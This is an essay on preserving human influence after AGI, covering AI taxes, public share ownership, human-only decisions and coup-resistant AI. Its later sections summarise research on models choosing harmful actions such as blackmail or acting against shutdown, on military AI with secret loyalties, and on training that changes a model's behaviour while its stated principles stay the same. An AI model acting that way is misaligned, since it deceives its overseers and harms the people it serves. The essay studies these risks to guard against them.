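Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates, partly to support people and partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. It is hard for one tax to both protect jobs and raise money. The clerk in the earlier example costs an employer $60,000 a year and could lose the job to an AI system costing $55,000. A $6,000 tax on the system would save the job but raise nothing. If the system's price later fell to $5,000, the tax would have to be more than $55,000 to save the job. The government would probably give up on saving it and keep the $6,000 tax for the revenue.

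Companies can also move to avoid taxes. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15% to stop undercutting each other, but in 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the agreement. A tax on AI services in the country where the customer lives would be harder to avoid, since a company can move its computers more easily than its customers. This works only as long as AI companies sell mainly to people, because companies that sold mostly to each other could all move together.

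A modest AI tax is ordinary policy, but one large enough to replace most people's wages would probably need rival countries to agree on it.

### Who can stop the payments

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains leverage over people when it pays their income. Someone who lives entirely on government payments has no other income to fall back on after annoying the government, whereas a worker can usually still find a private employer.

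Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016, when oil was cheap, the governor vetoed about half of the money, and each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, like other spending. A candidate who promised full dividends won the governorship in 2018, but Alaska has still paid less every year than the old formula would give. Most Alaskans could manage because they had other income, but the same cut would be a disaster for people with no wages.

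A country could write the payment into its constitution, which would have helped the Alaskans in court. But that protects people only while the government obeys the courts, and money alone does little to make it obey them.

### Owning part of the machines

Public ownership of shares in AI companies might make people less dependent on annual budgets. A public fund could buy the shares, or the government could take new ones as a tax or in return for subsidies. In August 2025 the American government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in return for grants, most of which it had already promised. The fund would pass dividends on to citizens and, unlike a tax office, could vote at shareholder meetings.

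Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Its example is encouraging for small countries with no large AI companies, since they too could own part of companies based elsewhere. But giving everyone in the world $10 a day from a fund that paid out 4% a year would take $750 trillion, about five times the value of all listed companies today. Such a fund could work only if it bought shares early and they rose enormously, so most governments would have to pay for it before their voters saw any need.

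A government can raid a public fund, so some people would prefer to give shares directly to individuals. Russia did something similar in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few years later a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's most valuable industry. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, but people would then be unable to sell them to raise money in an emergency.

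Duvenaud described a more personal kind of ownership to 80,000 Hours. He advises Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants people to own the AI that replaces them. A user uploads records of their work to a secure store, and the company trains an assistant on them. The user pays for the computing and keeps whatever the assistant earns. Wiblin asked how an AI copy of himself could compete with the most capable AI. Duvenaud agreed that in the long run the value of a person's data would fall to about zero, but thought people's knowledge of their own businesses and relationships might earn them money for a while longer. He also worries that the service could speed up disempowerment by encouraging everyone to build their own replacement.

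### Whether AI systems should own anything

Kulveit and colleagues would also restrict AI systems from owning assets. This addresses the gap in their economic argument, which depends on some owners not being people. Courts do not currently treat AI systems as legal owners, so at first legislators would only have to keep the law as it is. But an AI system can run a company that owns property. To close this loophole, the law would have to require every chain of corporate ownership to end with human owners.

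In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers nearly the opposite policy, under which AI systems would own themselves and companies would have to pay them. This would be fairer if the systems have moral status, give them less reason to seize power, and slow development by making AI labour more expensive. He has no settled view on how far such rights should go. If digital minds also got the vote, their numbers would soon give them almost all the political power. The policy is one of many possible measures he lists, and he says that nobody has vetted them deeply and that some may do harm.

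The two proposals are hard to combine. An AI system that was paid wages but didn't need food or housing could save nearly everything it earned, like the savers in the earlier example who ended up with most of the wealth. A compromise would be to pay AI systems but limit how much wealth they can accumulate.

### Decisions that only people may make

Laws that require people to make certain decisions would address what Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement, the removal of people from decisions. Legislators would list the most important decisions, such as whether to refuse someone welfare benefits. An AI system could prepare each case, but an official would have to decide it, give reasons and answer for the result on appeal.

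The European Union already has rules of this kind. Since 2018, people there have had a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects made by a machine alone. The EU's AI Act will also require two qualified people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

The obvious risk is that officials will approve everything. An official who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The European Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

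Airports test whether luggage screeners are paying attention by using software to insert fake images of weapons into X-rays, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. A benefits office could test its officials the same way with deliberately wrong recommendations. If the officials caught only 20 out of 100, their approval would be a weak safeguard against errors.

Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to evade these rules, and to try harder the more they lose by complying. If an AI system does a task in one minute and a person must then spend nine minutes checking it, a rival without the rule works ten times as fast. This delay matters much less in a court than in a bank or an army, because people can't move a divorce case to another country just because its courts use AI judges and are faster. Rules that require human decisions should therefore last longest in courts, elections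 and welfare offices, where such rules are also fairly ordinary. In markets and war, keeping them would require rivals to coordinate and give up large gains.

Rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither can easily check what the other does.

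AI could also help citizens take part in politics. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Japanese party, Team Mirai, that lets citizens report problems through an AI chatbot and turns those conversations into law. This could let people reach legislators without waiting for an election. But software that summarises thousands of complaints also influences which ones legislators notice, so it could be used to control the agenda. The party could reduce this risk by publishing the complaints, with names removed, so that anyone could check the summary.

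### AI systems that refuse to help a coup

A leader can attempt a coup with far fewer accomplices if AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials. Drawing on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, MacAskill proposes requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Outside testers would check the systems for secret loyalties, and tight security would stop even a company's senior executives from secretly changing a model. Several branches of government would supervise military AI, and the army would buy it from more than one company.

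Buying AI systems from several companies helps an army prevent a coup only if no single company's systems could carry it out. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having built in a loyalty to the same plotter. With one supplier, the plotter's chance of success is 10%. With three, it is 0.1% if the plotter needs all of them, 2.8% if any two are enough, and 27% if one is enough. The risks would not be independent if the companies had all built on the same underlying model.

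An instruction to follow the law can be hard to apply in a crisis. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. But South Korean presidents can legally declare martial law in an emergency, so a robot soldier would have had to judge within minutes whether this declaration was valid. A narrower rule, such as never preventing elected legislators from meeting, would be easier to apply and to test.

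A government could also change the law itself, for example by making it illegal to criticise certain groups. Law-abiding AI systems would then refuse to help those groups' critics organise. Duvenaud expects politicians to fight over the standing instructions that AI systems receive, and thinks some will win votes by promising to add a line that puts a favoured group first. He wants countries to treat these instructions as seriously as their constitutions. A country might require a large majority to change the few lines that protect elections, and let developers update the rest as the technology changes.

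He also thinks that people may get AI that is loyal to them only if they physically own it, so he is more favorable to openly available models. But those models could help someone build a biological weapon, and he doesn't know how to prevent that while leaving users free to oppose their government.

Most of these safeguards are ordinary measures for a democracy acting alone. Legislatures already supervise armies, and armies already buy from several suppliers. The difficulty is that a government has to install the safeguards before anyone attempts a coup. They would also need approval from the leaders they would restrain.

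### Preventing one country from dominating

Safeguards against coups within a country don't stop that country from dominating others. MacAskill worries that even a democracy might turn autocratic if it dominated the world and no longer needed human labour. He suggests a multilateral project to build AGI, or a promise by the leading country to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty.

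He argues that a certain 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Both options give the same share on average, so this is true only for someone who values each extra share less than the one before. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, the certain 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble 0.80. Valuing shares this way seems reasonable for a country that wants to be safe and rich, but a leader who mainly wanted to dominate others might prefer the gamble.

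The leading country would also need a reason to keep its promise afterwards. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have some leverage now because they make chips or the equipment used to produce them. Forethought suggests that democratic allies of the United States increase this leverage by building more chip factories and data centres. But the leverage would last only until the leading country could replace their products. A multilateral project has all three features of an extraordinary intervention, and MacAskill thinks one that includes China is extremely unlikely in the current political climate. He notes, however, that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars.

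### Agreements that expire

MacAskill proposes that when nobody knows the right answer, major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join an American-led project. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later, and those terms took effect four years after that.

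Renewal can become automatic. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it each year. Expiry can also harm the people a law protects. If a law guaranteeing people an income came up for renewal after they had lost their political influence, those in power could let it lapse. It would be safer to put expiry dates on grants of power, such as an agency's authority to block AI models, and to make basic protections permanent.

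MacAskill would also delay claims to resources in space. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured even a little of the rest could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. A treaty could restrict such claims once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Another agreement could include a clause requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system.

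Rivals would have to coordinate on these rules before the harm occurs. They would give up very little by agreeing today, because hardly anyone expects to settle other solar systems soon. MacAskill thinks such a clause might therefore meet little resistance. But the same lack of interest makes it hard to get governments to discuss it, and a country with a large head start might ignore the clause later.

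### Measuring a loss of influence

Governments could wait for evidence before taking the more expensive steps if they had a reliable measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several indicators for each part of society, but each could be misleading.

| System | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, AI spending without supervision | Labour's share also falls if people live off shares and choose to work less |
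| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by AI, how common and how deep relationships with AI are | AI may make most of the songs while people listen to few of them |
| State | How complex laws are, how much courts, policymakers and security forces use AI, whether votes still change outcomes | Tax law was hard to understand long before AI |

Kulveit and others have also been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They want to turn the dispute into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters can put probabilities on, instead of writing rival papers. When Duvenaud discussed the index in August 2025, one of the main obstacles was still defining what it means for a group of people to have agency.

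He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a sharp fall might mean that people had stopped meeting each other, though it might also mean that medicine had improved. He says rising living standards are no better as a sign of safety, since a turkey gets more evidence of the farmer's kindness with every meal until it is slaughtered. He also expects people to fight over the definitions. For example, if the law guaranteed humans a tenth of output, hybrids of people and machines might claim to be human and collect most of it.

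Surveys can show how people experience the change. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes questions asked every two months in many communities, including whether people know someone who has lost a job to automation and whether employers expect them to use AI. Small changes would take time to detect. With 1,000 respondents in each round, a figure near 20% would have to move by about 3.5 percentage points before the change was clearly more than chance. If the figure rose by one point every two months, that would take about eight months, which is still much faster than most legislatures act.

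Forecasts could give an earlier warning. Duvenaud and a few others are training language models only on text from before a certain date, then testing whether the models can predict what came next. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1970 might be tested on events in 1975. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult. The choice of questions can also give away the answer, since nobody would ask about a war between two countries without some reason to expect one. If the method worked, it could show what was likely to happen with and without a particular policy. Rival politicians might trust these forecasts more than they trust each other's experts.

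### What the post-AGI workshops found

Researchers have held a series of workshops on how societies might work after AGI. At the first, in July 2025, Richard Ngo proposed the parent-child relationship as a model for relations between beings with very unequal power. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar, suggested learning from corporations, which also have to be kept in line with the public good. Her approach can draw on centuries of evidence about what goes wrong.

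Neither talk amounted to a plan. Duvenaud, one of the organisers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. He feared the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

The draft programme for a second meeting that December, given in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, was more practical and included a talk on what a basic income would involve. Some participants left thinking that the field was starting to agree on useful ways to approach the problem, though still not on an answer.

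The organisers planned a third meeting for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still treats as an open question whether any stable political system would preserve human values that don't help in competition. Planned speakers included Paul Christiano on a typical, reasonably good future, David Krueger on how a pause would work and Samuel Hammond on statecraft after AGI. The topics are more specific than those of the first meeting, but they don't show that anyone had found the missing path.

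### Acting while people still have influence

Nearly all these proposals need a legislature that listens to voters, courts that enforce its laws and officials who obey the courts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three. They regard oversight rules and AI taxes as ways to gain time, because the pressure to evade them would keep growing.

Suppose a reform has a 20% chance of passing this year, and the chance falls by a quarter each year as people lose influence. A campaign that starts now has about a 57% chance of ever succeeding, compared with about 18% for one that starts five years later. If people's influence stayed the same, waiting would delay the reform but would not make it less likely to pass eventually.

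Governments tend to deal with visible crises before hidden structural risks. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that this habit is itself a cause of disempowerment, which people could not then reverse. A gradual loss of influence would seldom be a minister's most urgent problem, so governments would tend to put off dealing with it.

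One way around this is to pass laws now that take effect only when a set threshold is crossed. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit become available automatically when a state's unemployment rises far enough. A government could similarly promise that if labour's share of output fell below 50%, a tax on AI would rise and everyone would receive part of the proceeds. This would cost nothing today, and companies that say AI will not replace workers would find it awkward to object. A later legislature could still repeal the law just as it was about to take effect, and companies would have a strong reason to dispute how officials measured labour's share.

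The safeguards that keep elections meaningful and prevent coups therefore need to be in place before many people lose their jobs, because people would need them to win any other reforms. A national basic income can come later, provided that people can still make a government pay it.

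## Technical proposals for protecting human values

Laws can limit what people do with AI, but many researchers also hope to build some protection into the technology itself. Making every AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because systems that each serve their owner perfectly can together produce a result that all the owners reject.

Suppose ten farming companies pump water from the same underground reservoir, and each has an AI manager that faithfully maximises its owner's profit. Pumping more would let a company grow an extra $1 million of crops a year, but it would also lower the water level, adding $200,000 a year to every company's pumping costs. Whatever the other nine do, an AI that pumps more makes its owner $800,000 a year better off. But if all ten pump more, each company grows an extra $1 million of crops and pays an extra $2 million in pumping costs, so every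 owner loses $1 million a year.

None of the AI managers has made a mistake, and a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. "Aligned" can mean several things here:

- An AI aligned with a user does what the person giving it instructions wants.
- An AI aligned with an institution follows the company's aims even when an employee asks for something else.
- An AI aligned with the public also takes account of people who are neither users nor owners, such as villagers whose wells run dry.
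- A whole system of agents is aligned if people want what the agents produce together.

Satisfying the owners doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone else. If the ten AI managers agreed to pump less, all the owners would gain. The owners would also gain if the managers agreed to charge more for vegetables, but shoppers would lose. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without explicit agreement.

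Schaeffer's notes on Carlsmith's workshop talk describe the classic remedy for traps like the one at the reservoir, which is for the parties to foresee the harm and make credible commitments to avoid it. This is strong coordination, one of Assadi's three conditions for avoiding a future that nobody chose. The other two are world government and a defensive advantage. Most of the technical proposals would support coordination if they worked.

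### Keeping values intact inside institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues for aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. It describes how a value can get lost between the two. Someone joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. None of these figures distinguishes a good conversation from three hours of scrolling that the user regrets.

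Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how AI systems and institutions represent values. Records of people's choices don't distinguish values from addictions, and written instructions are often too vague. If a developer tells an AI to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the AI could reasonably give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. They instead propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why people care about something and how it relates to their other values. Two groups who disagree about free speech could then look for a shared reason behind their positions, which should make agreement easier.

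In one early version, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, such as whether it was kind or supportive, rather than whether they were for or against abortion. In their 2024 trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt the process represented them well.

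That trial tested only the first step, finding out what people value. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Its main weakness is that knowing what people value doesn't give a company a reason to act on it. The AI managers at the reservoir understood their owners perfectly well, but that didn't help. Similarly, a social network could know exactly which conversations its users value most and still show them whatever sells the most advertising.

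### AI delegates in markets and politics

An AI delegate learns what one person wants, then negotiates or votes for that person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) distinguishes this from electing an AI politician, because each citizen would control their own delegate. Delegates could make coordination much easier. Ten thousand households that share a reservoir can't easily meet and agree on a pumping limit, as ten owners could, but their delegates might agree on one in an afternoon.

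AI delegates can already handle small purchases. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them without consulting them again. The delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, though one participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

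Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own moves, and in a third it could move for the player. Groups did significantly better only in the third game, because players who got suggestions often changed or ignored good ones. Yet 44% of players preferred the AI that suggested moves, and only 19% preferred the one that could move for them. People may therefore turn down the kind of help that benefits them most.

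Political delegates are harder to judge, because a vote has no price to compare it with. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where delegates debate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join debates by itself, writing an opinion and ranking possible joint statements. The user can correct any of this later. By May 2026, the site's 159 delegates had produced 2,404 opinions.

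Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough because only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that some of the views the delegates expressed came from the model instead of their users.

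This problem could get worse if delegates voted for what they thought was good for people. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. Support for more immigration rose from 59% of votes when the models predicted how each person would vote to 92% when they judged each person's long-term interests, which was much closer to the models' own default view. This also brought the votes closer to expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as climate change. The voters were simulated, so the study can't show whether real people would accept either kind of delegate. But if millions of people relied on the same model to judge their interests, its developer could have more influence over an election than any party.

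### Whether delegates would favour the rich

Anthropic also ran versions of its market in which some participants had a weaker model without knowing it. The average price was about $20, and for the same item the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People rated deals by both models as equally fair. Telling a delegate to bargain hard made no significant difference, so better instructions could not make up for a weaker model. If buyers' 12% disadvantage also applied to a rent of $1,500 a month, a tenant with a weaker delegate would pay about $180 more each month and might never find out.

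Sharp and colleagues point out that rich people and companies could also afford more delegates. A property company could have hundreds of them searching for tenants who would accept a rent increase, or sending comments to a public consultation on rent control.

One reply is that a good delegate can help the other side too. In the chip game, players who were not using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated to it, because it proposed trades that benefited both parties. But everyone in a group had access to the same AI, so the experiment did not test what happens when one side has a better one. Anthropic's market did test this, and the side with the better model came out ahead.

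*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic AI delegate for everyone, and credentials that let delegates deal only with others of similar ability. A basic delegate would help most where people aren't competing. A delegate that can fill in a benefits form correctly gets its user the whole benefit, even if other people have better delegates. But in a rent negotiation, it would have to be nearly as good as the landlord's. Credentials would prevent mismatches only for people who can refuse to deal with a stronger delegate, and a tenant in a crowded city often can't.

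Inequality is also severe without delegates, since rich people already have lawyers and accountants while most others have neither. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that delegates could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. Delegates will probably narrow the gap between ordinary people and bureaucracies, but could increase inequality where two delegates bargain directly over money.

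### Moral fables and constitutions for AI

AI delegates are only as trustworthy as the models they run on. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of the AI research organisation Transluce, has proposed creating large collections of examples in which AI systems behave well, so that future models learn from them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he compared this to teaching children with moral fables. The proposal could support coordination without a treaty, because any developer who trained a model on public text would include the examples by default. However, a developer who wanted a ruthless model could still filter them out.

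Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI, then asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in situations such as an AI facing shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding text about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On questions that the added text did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. But the questions were multiple-choice, and choosing a good action is easier than carrying it out.

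Developers can teach a model written principles in much the same way. Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution, the status Duvenaud wants such documents to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI. In tests using fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

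Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model learns more from good examples when they include reasons. When they trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation, its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two open models on documents about a set of principles and then on examples of good behaviour. Bad behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other.

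This kind of training can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model read documents about a fictional charter for choosing which ships to send on trading runs. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an inspector who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change.

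The model was also unreliable on rules it had read about but not practised. It followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may use better methods. Still, a constitution for AI has to work in situations that nobody thought to include in training.

A national constitution has courts to interpret it and is hard to amend, whereas a company can retrain its model whenever it likes. Written principles could help rivals coordinate if they could verify which principles each other's systems followed. They could also make a world government less dangerous if it couldn't quietly rewrite them.

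### Tools that extend people's expertise

Better principles would not make employers need people. Workshop Labs, the start-up that trains an assistant on its user's own work, hopes to prolong the period in which AI makes people's skills more valuable. None of Assadi's conditions depends directly on such tools, which would help mainly by preserving people's income and bargaining power while others try to bring those conditions about.

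Results for similar tools are fairly encouraging. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance raised the productivity of less experienced staff, and the American payroll data on young workers are consistent with this. But Sharp and colleagues doubt that the benefit would last if AI could manage a whole process by itself. The chip game supports that doubt, since groups did best when the AI could move without waiting for a person. A fair test of Workshop Labs' idea would give some workers an assistant they own and others one their employer owns, then compare their pay a few years later.

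### Testing social forecasts on the past

People can agree to avoid a trap only if they see it coming. The forecasting models that Duvenaud and others are training on older text might help them do so. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested a simpler method, which was to tell ordinary models to use only what people knew before a certain date. The method failed in a test of nine models on 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

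In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a "vintage" model, only on books, newspapers and other text published before 1931. They measured how probable the model rated the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated descriptions of events after 1930 as less probable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probability levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in talkie's responses a second world war is unlikely and 2026 is a world of steamships and railroads.

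The rise in surprise mainly shows that the model's training data did not cover later events. To demonstrate foresight, the model would have to assign a higher probability to what happened than to plausible alternatives. Nobody seems to have tested this yet on slow social changes over several decades.

Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Talkie can reproduce some facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany, perhaps from later notes in old books or from misdated documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their text more strictly, but strict filters and early cutoff dates leave less training text. Their model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model a little over half its size answered 77%. A stronger model might have foreseen a social change that such a weak one missed.

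Finance offers more outcomes to test, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces chat models with strict cutoff dates for forecasting research. Yet *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) finds that comparisons of economic forecasts have little power to detect whether a model is using knowledge of the future, because there are so few data points. Major social changes are far rarer. Even with 20 suitable yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Researchers also can't check forecasts about the policies a country rejected, because history shows only the results of the policy it chose.

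### Checking on rivals and defending against them

At the 2025 workshop, Beatrice Erkers of the organisation Existential Hope described two possible near-term futures. In one, countries coordinate to keep AI as a tool and limit autonomous AGI. In the other, called "d/acc", decentralised technology shapes what happens, especially technology that favours defence. These futures closely match two of Assadi's conditions, coordination and defensive advantage, and each needs its own inventions.

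Coordination needs a way to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. In a design that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would give inspectors a record of each training run, and the inspectors would check that snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records. If they examined 1% of all chips, their chance of finding at least one of the *k* chips in a secret training run would be

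1 − 0.99^*k*.

That is about 63% for 100 chips and more than 99% for 500. Large secret runs would therefore be hard to hide, but small ones could escape detection. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with small runs.

The method works only for chips that the inspectors know about. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware that saves the snapshots. The contest to write dishonest warhead-checking software exposed the same difficulty. A trial with cooperative companies would reveal little about how well the system works against a government that wants to cheat. The checks could also help a world government enforce its rules, including bad ones.

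Defensive cybersecurity would let people rely less on agreements. Defenders can use AI to search their own software for flaws before anyone else sees it. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 50 flaws and the defenders have a 98% chance of finding each, they still have about a 64% chance of missing at least one.

A stronger defence is to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, but the work took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI that is good at mathematics could make this affordable for banks and power grids. Such a proof covers only what the specification describes, so it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

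Secure software also protects only against hacking. A town with unhackable computers might still lose its farmland to a richer buyer, or its independence to a neighbour with more drones.
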